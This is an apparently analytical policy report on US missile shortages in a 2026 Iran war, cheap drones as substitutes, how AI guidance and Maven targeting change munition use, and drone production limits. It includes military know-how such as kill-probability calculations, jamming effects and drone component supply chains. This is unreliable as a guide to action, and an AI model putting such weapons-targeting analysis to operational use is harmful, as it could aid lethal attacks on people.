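Other efforts date from around the same time. President Trump signed an executive order on drones in June 2025, Congress funded Drone Dominance in July, and the Pentagon formally asked companies for proposals that December. LUCAS took 18 months to develop and was used in combat during the first campaign against Iran, so its designers must have started in 2024 or earlier.

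The target for Drone Dominance is even harder to reconcile with a shortage effect. Owen West (2026), the Pentagon's senior adviser on the programme, gave the lower goal of 200,000 drones in Senate testimony on 12 February, about two weeks before the war began. Seven months later, after the war had drained US missile stocks, the goal was the same. If the shortage had been driving purchases of small drones, the goal should have gone back up.

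The war seems to have sped up some other purchases. During the fighting, the Army bought the Merops drones to counter Shaheds. On 13 May, the Pentagon announced the agreements for 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles, and expects the first 1,000 from one manufacturer, Anduril, in 2027. The Army also began looking for a cheap air-defence interceptor in May, on what it calls a "compressed" timeline. The shortage may therefore have affected air defence and cruise missiles more than the small drones that get most of the attention.

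US missile stocks were low long before 2026, which is an objection to this test because Replicator might have been a late response to that older shortage. Foreign Policy's *The Pentagon Isn't Buying Enough Ammo* (2024) reports that campaigns as small as the 1999 air war over Kosovo and the 2014 operation against Islamic State nearly exhausted some precision weapons. But in 2024, while Replicator was under way, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.2 billion less for its main precision munitions than the year before. It would probably not have cut that request if it had been worried enough about missile stocks to develop substitutes.

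The 2027 budget request shows no clear move away from expensive missiles either. It raises the number of Tomahawks from 57 to 1,049 and the number of PAC-3 MSE interceptors from 341 to 3,203. CSIS calculates that 49 per cent of the guided munitions in the request cost less than $600,000 each, and that this share will rise to over 70 per cent by fiscal 2031. These are shares of units rather than spending. If the Pentagon bought 70 missiles at $300,000 each and 30 at $3 million each, the cheaper ones would make up 70 per cent of the missiles but only 19 per cent of the total cost.

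The Pentagon was slow to spend even the money that Congress had set aside for cheap weapons. The 2025 reconciliation law included at least $7.7 billion to get them into production soon, but Doshi and colleagues found in August 2026, after five months of acute shortage, that more than 90 per cent of it was still unspent. They blame a government shutdown and arguments within the executive branch, among other things. Buying a drone also doesn't mean that a unit knows how to use it, and Steckler counts eight bottlenecks in the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the case study.

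### Which missiles can cheap drones replace?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *Out of Ammo*, is among the main advocates of precise mass, the use of many cheap guided weapons where armed forces once used a few expensive ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *First Ukraine, Now Iran* predicts that precise mass will become a regular feature of war.

*Out of Ammo* argues that the Pentagon should order large numbers of drones and cheap cruise missiles now, because China's leaders want to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. According to the report, factories can't build enough submarines or high-end missiles within two years, but they could build enough drones and cheap cruise missiles, and the war in Ukraine shows that production can grow that fast. The Pentagon would have to accept weapons that are merely good enough and expect some of the investments to fail. The report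 also suggests splitting production of the LUCAS drone among several manufacturers, as the United States did during the Second World War, when many shipyards built the same Liberty cargo ship.

*Drones, Missiles, and the U.S. Munitions Shortage*, a September 2026 study by Philip Sheers and Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses the growing enthusiasm for "affordable mass". How well a cheap drone can replace a missile depends on the distance, the target and the missile's purpose.

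The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a drone that flies 15 kilometres is useful only to troops already on Taiwan or on a ship close by. LUCAS has a longer range, which CSIS gives as 500 miles (about 800 kilometres) and *Out of Ammo* gives as roughly 2,000 kilometres. Either would be enough to reach Taiwan from Okinawa, but not from Guam, which is about 2,700 kilometres away. The shorter the range, the more launchers have to be placed where Chinese missiles can easily hit them. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) warns against relying heavily on drones for this reason. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) says that by November CSIS was describing the missile shortage itself as a range problem.

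Long distances are a bigger problem for slow drones, because a ship can move before they arrive. A Shahed-type drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so a trip of 800 kilometres takes more than four hours. In that time a ship moving at 20 knots can travel about 160 kilometres, and a drone sent to fixed coordinates would miss it. To hit the ship, the drone needs either a working data link or sensors and software that can search for the target. A long-range drone for use against ships in the Pacific therefore needs AI much more than one aimed at a fuel depot.

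On price alone, the argument for precise mass is strong, even allowing for smaller warheads. A JASSM costs $2.6 million and delivers about 450 kilograms. *Out of Ammo* gives the LUCAS drone a payload of 50 to 150 kilograms, so delivering the same weight would take three to nine drones and cost roughly $165,000 to $500,000. If each drone carried only 50 kilograms, and defences shot down four out of five drones but no JASSMs, the cost would be about equal.

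Several small drone warheads can't always replace one large missile warhead. The JASSM's warhead is built to break through concrete and explode inside. Nine small explosions on the roof of a bunker may do little harm to the people underneath. Drones are a much better substitute against targets in the open, such as radars, parked aircraft and fuel tanks.

The missile shortage is most serious in ballistic missile defence, where drones help least. A propeller-driven interceptor can catch a Shahed drone, but not a ballistic missile descending at thousands of kilometres an hour. CNAS (2026) pointed out in March that interceptors would be even more valuable in a war with China, because its missile forces are far larger and more sophisticated than Iran's. The Pentagon wants cheaper interceptors. The Missile Defense Agency is aiming for less than $750,000 each, and Lockheed Martin has announced a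 Patriot interceptor at less than half the price of the current model. Their lower price would come from simpler rocket designs rather than AI.

Cheap weapons can run short too. In March the Army was using Coyotes, its small counter-drone interceptors, faster than suppliers could deliver them, according to CNAS. Experts interviewed for *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) also doubted that low-cost munitions would immediately fix the stockpile problem.

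The two camps are closer than this list may suggest. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a $5,000 drone can replace a Tomahawk. *Out of Ammo* recommends a "high-low" mix of expensive and cheap weapons. Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, proposes the same for the Pacific, combining a smaller stock of precision missiles with long-range drones that can carry different payloads.

It is unclear how many of the targets in a war over Taiwan a cheap weapon could reach and destroy. The drones that the Pentagon is buying in the largest numbers are the least suited to that war. The cheap cruise missiles look like the best substitutes for Tomahawks and JASSMs, but they can work with little AI. The missile shortage could therefore do a lot to change what the Pentagon buys for the Pacific but fairly little to put more AI into service.

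### Smaller wars as a source of demand

Wars use up weapons stocks and also show other countries which weapons work. Kempkey and colleagues examine this second effect in their August 2026 paper on wars that are not fought between great powers. Their definition includes a great power fighting a smaller state, so it covers the wars in both Ukraine and Iran.

The first of their two claims, which they call "close to certain", is that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons. Armies in Ukraine have tested AI-assisted targeting and drone autonomy under real jamming and fire, and have cut development cycles from years to months. One Ukrainian system, Avengers, scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The knowledge then spreads to other countries and armed groups. By one estimate, about four-fifths of the most important electronics in Russia's drones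 come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory, and lessons from Iranian-designed Shaheds in Ukraine have gone into later versions for the Houthis and Hezbollah. American engineers also copied an Iranian drone to make LUCAS, which US forces then used against Iran.

The other claim is that this feeds an arms race among the great powers and makes a war between them more likely. When one country demonstrates a weapon, its rivals feel they have to match it, and if leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons win wars, they will try to outproduce each other. Kempkey and colleagues think these pressures are likely to grow, but they leave open whether the result would be a great-power war. Cheap drones may favour the defender, since they have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, and a defender's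 advantage tends to make attacking less tempting. Kempkey and colleagues also take seriously Scharre's view that competition in military AI isn't a true arms race.

Their evidence is much better for the spread of technology than for its effect on great-power budgets. They can point to particular parts, factories and designs moving from one country to another. On budgets, they observe that armed forces moved money into autonomous systems after drones did well in Ukraine, which doesn't establish that the war was the reason. They concede that much of the investment "may owe little" to any particular demonstration. The Pentagon, for example, announced Replicator 18 months into the war in Ukraine but justified it by the size of China's forces.

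The Iran war makes the causes even harder to separate, because it depleted American missile stocks and showed what cheap drones can do in the same few weeks. The Army's purchase of 13,000 Merops interceptors could be a response to either. Comparing the United States with China is one way to tell them apart, because China watched the war without firing any of its own missiles. If China now buys AI-enabled drones as eagerly as the United States does, a missile shortage can't be the reason.

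## Does AI make a limited stock of weapons last longer or run out sooner?

AI can also make an armed force use up its existing weapons more slowly or more quickly. Guidance software on a drone raises the chance of a hit, so a unit needs fewer drones for each target. Targeting software at a headquarters helps staff find and approve more targets a day, so the same unit has more to shoot at. The stock lasts longer only if better aim saves more weapons than faster targeting uses up.

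### How many weapons does one target need?

Suppose each weapon has a probability p of destroying its target. The chance that a single weapon fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n weapons all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A commander who wants to destroy the target with probability P therefore needs

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

weapons, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for a commander who wants a 90 per cent chance of success.

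| Chance that each weapon succeeds | Weapons needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 90% | 1 |

Raising the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent saves nine weapons per target, while raising it from 70 to 90 per cent saves only one more. AI guidance therefore helps most with weapons that usually miss, such as small drones flown by hand. It can't save many satellite-guided bombs, because one is often enough already.

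The formula assumes that the commander fires all the weapons before seeing any results, but drone crews can often send one drone at a time and stop when the target is destroyed. With a 20 per cent success rate and a limit of 11 drones, such a crew would use 4.6 drones on average. With a 70 per cent rate and a limit of two, it would use 1.3. AI would still save many drones, but the ratio between the two cases falls from 5.5 to 3.5.

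The formula also assumes that the shots are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't change the chance that the next weapon will miss. Jamming breaks this assumption. Annahar's *From Ukraine to Iran* reports that Russian jamming diverted some of the American HIMARS missiles that Ukraine fired, until the Ukrainians found a way round it. A software fault could have the same effect on every drone that runs the same program.

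Suppose that on one day in five, jamming or a fault defeats every drone of a certain model, and that on the other four days each drone succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 70 per cent. But two drones sent at the same target destroy it only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent if the shots were independent, and even a hundred drones would not raise the figure above 80 per cent. An army can avoid this by mixing drones that run different software, but that is harder if it has standardised on one cheap model.

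### When faster targeting cancels the saving

The next table applies these figures to an imaginary stock of 1,000 weapons with no new deliveries.

| Targets attacked per day | Weapons per target | Days until the stock is gone | Targets attacked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 9 | about 90 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 500 |
| 55 | 2 | 9 | 500 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 500 |

Better aim alone makes the stock last 50 days instead of nine. If the number of targets attacked also rises from 10 to 55 a day, the stock again lasts about nine days, and at 100 a day it lasts five. In general, AI shortens the life of a stock whenever it increases the number of targets attacked per day by a larger factor than it reduces the number of weapons used per target.

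Running out sooner isn't necessarily worse. In the last row, the force attacks more than five times as many targets before running out of weapons as it does in the first row. Using up weapons that quickly works well if the war ends on day five, but it is dangerous if the enemy is still fighting on day six and replacements take three years.

### Lanchester's square law

The weapons-per-target formula doesn't account for an enemy who shoots back. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester did so in a theory of combat that he published in 1914. In his model, every survivor on either side can fire at any enemy. The larger force does more damage each minute, which leaves fewer enemies to fire back, so it also loses fewer of its own units. Under Lanchester's square law, the strength of a force is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force half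 the size of its enemy needs units that are four times as effective to fight to a draw.

For example, suppose 1,000 launchers each hit with 20 per cent of their shots. An opponent whose launchers fire just as often but hit 70 per cent of the time would need about 535 of them to be equally strong. Its shots are 3.5 times as accurate, but this makes up for only 1.9 times as many enemy launchers. Under the law, a small force would need a very large gain in accuracy from better software to match a much larger one.

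Lanchester's equations fit missile and drone exchanges imperfectly, though. A missile is gone after one shot, so the units in the equations would have to be launchers or drone crews, and Lanchester assumed that these never run out of ammunition. His measure of effectiveness also combines rate of fire with accuracy, so a force that uses AI to shoot faster looks stronger in his equations even when it would soon run out of ammunition.

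Missiles also tend to arrive in salvos, and defences can stop only so many at once. Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer, developed a model for this kind of fight. Suppose a ship can stop 20 incoming missiles. If an enemy fires 40 and half of them are on course, the ship stops them all. If better guidance puts 30 of the 40 on course, 10 get through. Firing 60 of the old missiles would also put 30 on course, so here a 50 per cent gain in accuracy has the same effect as a 50 per cent gain in numbers. A modest improvement in either accuracy or numbers can decide the outcome when a salvo is close to the limit of what the defences can stop.

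### How often do AI-guided drones hit?

The most detailed public figures come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures are consistent, since a crew that flies one drone at a time and hits 12 per cent of the time needs about eight.

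Most of the gain comes from the last part of the flight. The portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment reach only 200 to 300 metres, while drones with recognition software can lock onto a target from about a kilometre away in combat. The software also removes the two-to-three-second signal delay that makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

The average saving may be smaller than these figures suggest. Bondar's figures come from interviews, including with companies that sell the software, rather than from a controlled trial. The sample was also small, because Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones. Crews that got the new drones first may have been better than average or had easier targets.

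The success rate without AI is uncertain too. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeeded in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that very skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who gave 30 to 50 per cent as the general rate for manually flown drones in 2024. If he was right, a 90 per cent chance of success took between four and seven drones without AI and two with it, which is a much smaller saving than from 11 to two.

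A hit doesn't always destroy the target either. Bondar writes that AI-guided drones strike within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest spot. If only half of the hits destroyed the target, a drone with a 70 per cent chance of hitting would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying it, and the commander would need six drones instead of two.

Later reports support this but add few numbers. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the Washington research institute ISW, found in June 2025 that both Russia and Ukraine were having trouble developing and using drones with machine learning. Sources especially disagree about whether such drones can hit moving targets. Manufacturers told Bondar that one widely used system can hit vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*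 says the drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet".

According to the military news site Trench Art, AI guidance has since spread, reaching short-range drones on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race* reported in May 2026 that AI control in the last few hundred metres can make a novice pilot four times as effective, though it doesn't name the source of the data. At that rate, a novice who hits 10 to 15 per cent of the time would hit 40 to 60 per cent of the time, still below Bondar's range, and would need three to five drones per target instead of 15 to 22.

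The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Avengers, the software that scans drone video, detects 70 per cent of enemy equipment. This figure does not measure how often drones hit their targets.

AI guidance probably cuts the number of small drones used per target by a factor of two to five when jamming is heavy and the pilots are inexperienced. The reduction is smaller for expert pilots.

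### How many more targets can AI find?

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike each one. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the project's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

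US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Breaking Defense and others at a technology fair that Maven had supported strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the same total, citing US Central Command, which ran the campaign. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the total had reached 13,000 after one month, which would mean about 430 a day.

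How much of this was due to AI is much less certain. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* says that the United States and Israel together probably flew more attack missions on the first day than the roughly 1,300 that US forces flew on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003, when the deployed forces were much larger. CNAS's *Can the United States Sustain Its War Against Iran?* (2026) counts about 1,000 US missions on the first day against Iran and compares the pace to the opening weeks of those two earlier wars, which US forces fought without Maven. These comparisons show that US forces could fight at a very high tempo before they had AI. They don't refute the claim of a tenfold increase, because they count missions rather than targets, and one aircraft can hit several targets.

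The first day is also a poor test of fast targeting, because staff had months to prepare. Israeli planners had already compiled a list of thousands of Iranian targets, according to The Economist, which thinks AI had played only a limited part so far. A better test would be how quickly commanders found and struck new targets after the first week. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven had cut the time to coordinate strikes in the region from weeks to hours, but he runs the office responsible for Maven and was asking Congress to support it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, relies on media reports when it describes how important Maven was to the tempo of the war.

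Israel's military said it struck about 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 a day. In its 51-day war there in 2014, it struck 5,000 to 6,000, or about 100 to 120 a day. By 2023 Israel had AI systems such as Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets, but its government also had a much larger aim than in 2014, which was to destroy Hamas. The figures are consistent with the claim that AI made the roughly fourfold increase possible, but they don't show that AI caused it.

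A target on a list may also be the wrong thing to hit, and the weapons-per-target formula would still count a hit on it as a success. Israeli analysts told The Economist that strikes in Gaza had killed civilians in buildings that Hamas had used and then left. An outdated entry may also explain the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war.

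### More targets, but which weapons?

In the first four days of the Iran war, US forces fired "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" with the help of an AI model, according to a Pentagon court statement quoted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). The statement was written to help defend a power plant that supplies the model's developer, and it doesn't include a count of the targets destroyed. Still, the figures suggest that US forces used about one weapon per target. At that rate, better aim could save almost no weapons, and every extra target uses another weapon.

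The answer then depends on the type of weapon. By the estimates given earlier, US forces used a little over 2,100 Tomahawk, JASSM and PrSM missiles in the whole campaign. Even if each missile hit a different target, they would account for only about one in six of the 13,000 targets. US forces must have hit most of the rest with bombs and other shorter-range weapons, of which CNAS says the United States has hundreds of thousands. Fast targeting therefore put little strain on the total stock of weapons, but it could use up the long-range missiles in a war where aircraft can't get close to their targets.

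Software that ranks weapons for each target could make a limited stock last longer by reserving scarce missiles for targets that nothing else can reach. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel as Maven's criteria. Adding the number of missiles left would be a small change to the program, but commanders would have to accept a slower strike with a bomb when a missile was ready. AI can also save weapons after a strike, since Maven helps staff assess the damage and so avoid attacking a target that is already destroyed.

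### Can software save interceptors?

The attacker decides how many targets an air-defence crew faces. Faster software may help the crew engage missiles that would otherwise get through, but it can't increase the number of incoming missiles. AI is therefore more likely to save weapons in defence than in attack.

The Iran war showed how wasteful defence can be without good information. *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a commentary from the London research institute RUSI, says that Iran damaged at least a dozen US and allied radars and satellite terminals, and warns of crews using 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile, or eight Patriots on one drone. Under the formula, a crew that wants a 99 per cent chance of stopping a missile needs four interceptors if each succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but 11 if radar damage cuts that rate to 35 per cent. FPRI's *Over 5000 munitions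 shot in the first 96 hours* (2026) gives the same explanation for why damaged sensors increase interceptor use.

Software can combine data from the radars that still work, stop two batteries from firing at the same missile, and assign the cheapest weapon that can intercept it. Israel's Iron Dome has done something similar since 2011. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the crew can let a rocket fall if it is heading for an empty field.

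Suppose an enemy sends 80 drones and 20 ballistic missiles, and the defenders fire two Patriots at each, using 200 in total. If software assigns guns and small interceptors to the drones, the defenders use 40 Patriots. If the crews also wait to see whether the first Patriot hits before firing a second, and each Patriot hits 70 per cent of the time, they use 26 on average. But a ballistic missile comes down so fast that there is often no time to wait and fire again, so 40 is more realistic.

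RUSI estimates that the coalition spent at least $19 billion on interceptors in 16 days, but only about $25 million on half a million rounds of gun ammunition. It reports that Ukrainian advisers thought coalition crews were "firing thoughtlessly". There was a lot of waste for software to remove, but software can only assign a cheap weapon that is already in the right place. Guns and small interceptors have a short range, so each base needs its own.

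### When does each effect win, and what does it do to demand for AI?

In Ukraine, better aim probably saves more drones per target than faster targeting uses up, but the stock doesn't grow as a result. There are more Russian targets within range than drones to attack them, so a unit that needs fewer drones for one target uses the rest on others. Each delivery of drones therefore destroys more targets. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

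Against Iran, US weapons were already accurate, so faster targeting had a larger effect than improved accuracy until the targets ran out. By July, the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Israel also ran out of targets in Lebanon in 2006, long before modern AI. In a war with China, the missiles would probably run out before the targets, because CNAS expects far more military targets there, most of them harder to strike.

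AI guidance can save money on weapons that often miss, and it is worth even more when those weapons are in short supply. Suppose a drone costs $500 and AI raises its success rate from 20 to 70 per cent. A crew flying one drone at a time would use an average of five drones per target without AI and about 1.4 with it. The five ordinary drones would cost $2,500, so an AI drone would save money at any price below $1,750. The software and extra chip could therefore cost up to $1,250, more than twice the price of the drone. Ukraine's defence ministry now wants AI on every front-line drone.

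Demand for targeting software can reinforce itself for a different reason. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo had put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". The number of Maven users quadrupled during the war, according to Stanley, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Palantir says the number had already been doubling every six months for more than two years, so the missile shortage can't have started this growth.

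When missiles are scarce, choosing targets well matters much more than finding more of them. A commander with 500 missiles and a list of 10,000 targets gains little from a list of 20,000. Software that picked the 500 targets most worth striking would help far more, but it is harder to build because someone must first decide what each target is worth. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that current systems mainly generate as many high-value targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory.

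## What limits the output of drones?

Drone production seems to be free of the limits that hold back missile production. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024 and expects to build about seven million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. US production of the Javelin missile, by comparison, rose by 14 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

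Small drones are easy to make, so output depends mostly on the supply of parts and the money to buy them. A workshop can assemble one from parts that are also used in hobby aircraft, phones and electric bicycles, and a new worker can learn the job in weeks. Many of the parts come from China.

### The parts of a small attack drone

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine has a carbon-fibre frame and four electric motors. Its pilot steers using video from a camera in the nose, so it is called a first-person-view (FPV) drone.

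| Part | Main makers | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and their magnets | China, which makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets | Ukrainian or Taiwanese motors, often with Chinese magnets |
| Battery | China, for most lithium cells | South Korean or Japanese cells, usually dearer |
| Flight controller (keeps the drone level) | China, and increasingly Ukraine | Boards from Taiwan or the United States |
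| Camera | China | Daylight cameras are easy to replace, thermal ones much harder |
| Onboard AI computer | US and Chinese designers, with most chips made in Asia | A simpler chip, or a human pilot |
| Radio link | China and Ukraine | Optical fibre or a satellite terminal |
| Optical fibre | China, for over 60 per cent of world output | Radio, a satellite terminal or AI guidance |
| Explosive | A few specialised factories | Old rocket warheads and grenades |

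Getting enough magnets for drones is easier than finding a factory outside China that can turn them into millions of cheap motors. Drones need very little magnet material. If each drone has four motors and each motor contains 10 grams, seven million drones a year need 280 tonnes. The world makes well over 200,000 tonnes a year, and Japan alone could supply the 280 tonnes.

A shortage of explosive could limit drone output in a larger war. Three million attack drones carrying 1.5 kilograms each would need 4,500 tonnes, enough to fill more than 400,000 modern American 155-millimetre shells. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and is only now building a new plant.

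Optical fibre has been Ukraine's scarcest drone part in 2026. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries the video and the pilot's commands so that jammers can't block them. In the spring, the price of suitable fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to *Россия мастерски переиграла Киев* (2026), an abridged translation of a Financial Times article published by the Russian state outlet ИноСМИ. The Serbian newspaper Politika gives the same prices in *Русија и Украјина у трци за кинеским оптичким влакнима* (2026). The founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries said that the fibre for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000.

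Suppose a fibre-optic drone with a 30-kilometre range costs $500 before adding the fibre. A budget of $10 million then buys about 16,000 drones if fibre costs $4 a kilometre, but only about 7,100 if it costs $30.

Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that some manufacturers had to fill old contracts at a loss. One of them, Ptashka Drones, stopped taking new orders after its Chinese supplier asked for an extra $20 a kilometre, according to Tech Trenches' *Silicon Valley Eats the War*. In May a member of a Ukrainian unit told DroneXL (2026) that fibre-optic drones were used "not as much" as before.

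Total deliveries of fibre-optic drones still rose, even though the price rise made them much more expensive. Ukraine's defence ministry changed its purchasing system to keep deliveries steady, and in under four months it delivered 92 per cent as many of these drones as in the whole previous year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. That is an annual rate of at least 2.8 times the previous year's. By September, fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

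Makers who gave up on fibre have often turned to radio links or to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. Expensive fibre should also make AI guidance more attractive, but there is little sign yet that AI has been the main replacement.

### Long-range drones need engines

A long-range drone such as the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, needs a navigation antenna that resists jamming and a warhead of 50 to 90 kilograms, which uses as much explosive as 33 to 60 small drones. It needs no optical fibre or large battery, because it flies to preset coordinates on a small petrol engine.

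The engine is probably the first part to run short, because few companies make light piston engines of about 50 horsepower in large numbers. Russia depends partly on China for them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese engines for another Russian long-range drone, the Garpiya, had reached the factory in shipments labelled as industrial refrigeration units.

Even so, these drones are easier to make than missiles. Ukraine's Neptune cruise missile is made for the same war and backed by the same government, yet the head of its manufacturer expects output to stay below 1,000 in 2026, according to *Ukraine’s defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ* (Vivdych, 2026).

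### How many drones does each country build?

Estimates for the same country can differ by a factor of two or three. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). His figure for current output is well above the seven million in the Wall Street Journal's November report, but he may have been describing what factories could make at full capacity.

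The Financial Times article forecasts 3.5 million FPV drones for Russia in 2026 and at least three million for Ukraine. Ukraine estimates that Russia will use about 10 million drones of all kinds in 2026 and perhaps 20 million in 2027, according to the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал's *Росія може застосувати проти України 20 мільйонів дронів у 2027 році* (2026). Reconnaissance drones and decoys could explain some of the gap between the two 2026 figures for Russia. Ukraine also has a reason to estimate high, because the EU's defence commissioner cited its estimate when he explained why Ukraine needs more money.

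China publishes no figure for military drones. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year, and that China could probably make more than twice as many. His estimate for China was of industrial capacity, much of which now serves civilian customers. The US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year.

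| Country | Recent output | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 7–10 million a year (2026) | Up to 20 million in 2027 |
| Russia | 3.5 million FPV drones (2026); perhaps 10 million of all kinds used | Perhaps 20 million used in 2027 |
| China | Unknown; could probably make more than 8 million a year | No public target |
| United States | About 50,000 a year bought by the Army (2025) | More than 200,000 small attack drones by the end of 2027 |

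Orders can grow much faster than deliveries. By October 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 but received only about 3.7 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Some of that difference is the normal delay between order and delivery. The American Drone Dominance programme has had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

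No country publishes how many of its drones have working autonomy. The best public clue for Ukraine is from July 2025, when the American company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. If Ukraine built four million drones that year, those kits would have equipped less than 1 per cent of them. Ukrainian companies also make guidance modules, and AI guidance has spread since, so the share in 2026 is probably higher. But units may fly some drones equipped with AI by hand because the software doesn't work well enough.

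### Ukraine's idle factories

American missile makers have large orders that they can't fill for years, while Ukrainian officials say their country's factories could build more than the state can afford. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, put the industry's production capacity for 2026 at $55 billion, according to The Recursive's *Ukraine Projects $55B in Defense Production Capacity* (2026).

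The EU has lent Ukraine €60 billion for defence in 2026 and 2027, or about $34 billion a year. Even if Ukraine spent all of it at home, the loan would use only about 60 per cent of that capacity. The loan also has to pay for foreign weapons that Ukraine can't make, such as air-defence missiles. Ukraine has its own budget and other donors, but in December its defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that the army needed €150 billion for 2027 and had found €110 billion, according to *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027* (Mukhina, 2026). He also set a goal of having more FPV drones and several times more long-range drones than Russia.

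Allies have tried to use the idle factories. In 2024 Denmark began buying weapons for Ukraine directly from Ukrainian manufacturers, starting with 18 howitzers, instead of sending weapons from its own stocks. The Netherlands now buys from them too. Under a programme called Build with Ukraine, companies also make Ukrainian weapons in allied countries, where Russian missiles are less of a threat. Ukraine has also begun to reopen its arms exports, which it had largely stopped in 2022.

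The EU is shifting money towards drones. Drones made up 31 per cent of Ukraine's weapons needs by value in early 2026 and will make up 62 per cent in 2027, EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius said, according to the Belarusian news site Хартия'97 (*Евросоюз поможет Украине получить до 20 млн дронов*, 2026). The EU hopes to help Ukraine get up to 20 million drones in 2027 and has planned €14.4 billion for drones and ammunition. Even if all of that went on 20 million drones, it would provide only €720 for each, so either nearly all of them will be small or somebody else will have to pay for many of them.

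Aloian's $55 billion is a projection from an official who is looking for buyers, and factories that have the capacity may not find the parts and workers to use it. Ukrainian manufacturers also told the Wall Street Journal that many skilled workers had gone abroad or to the front. They have trouble finding space to expand, because landlords don't want Russia to bomb their buildings. Some companies are moving production or headquarters abroad. Swarmer, which writes software for autonomous drones, is now based in Texas.

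Part of the funding problem is delay, because a small manufacturer can't buy motors now with a loan that arrives next year. In October, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available for 2026 was still unused, according to Powers.

Drone deliveries nearly quadrupled within a year as funding rose, which could not have happened if the factories had already been at full capacity. Money is probably the main limit at today's output, but at 20 million drones a year the main limit might be workers or Chinese parts.

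### How China's export controls work

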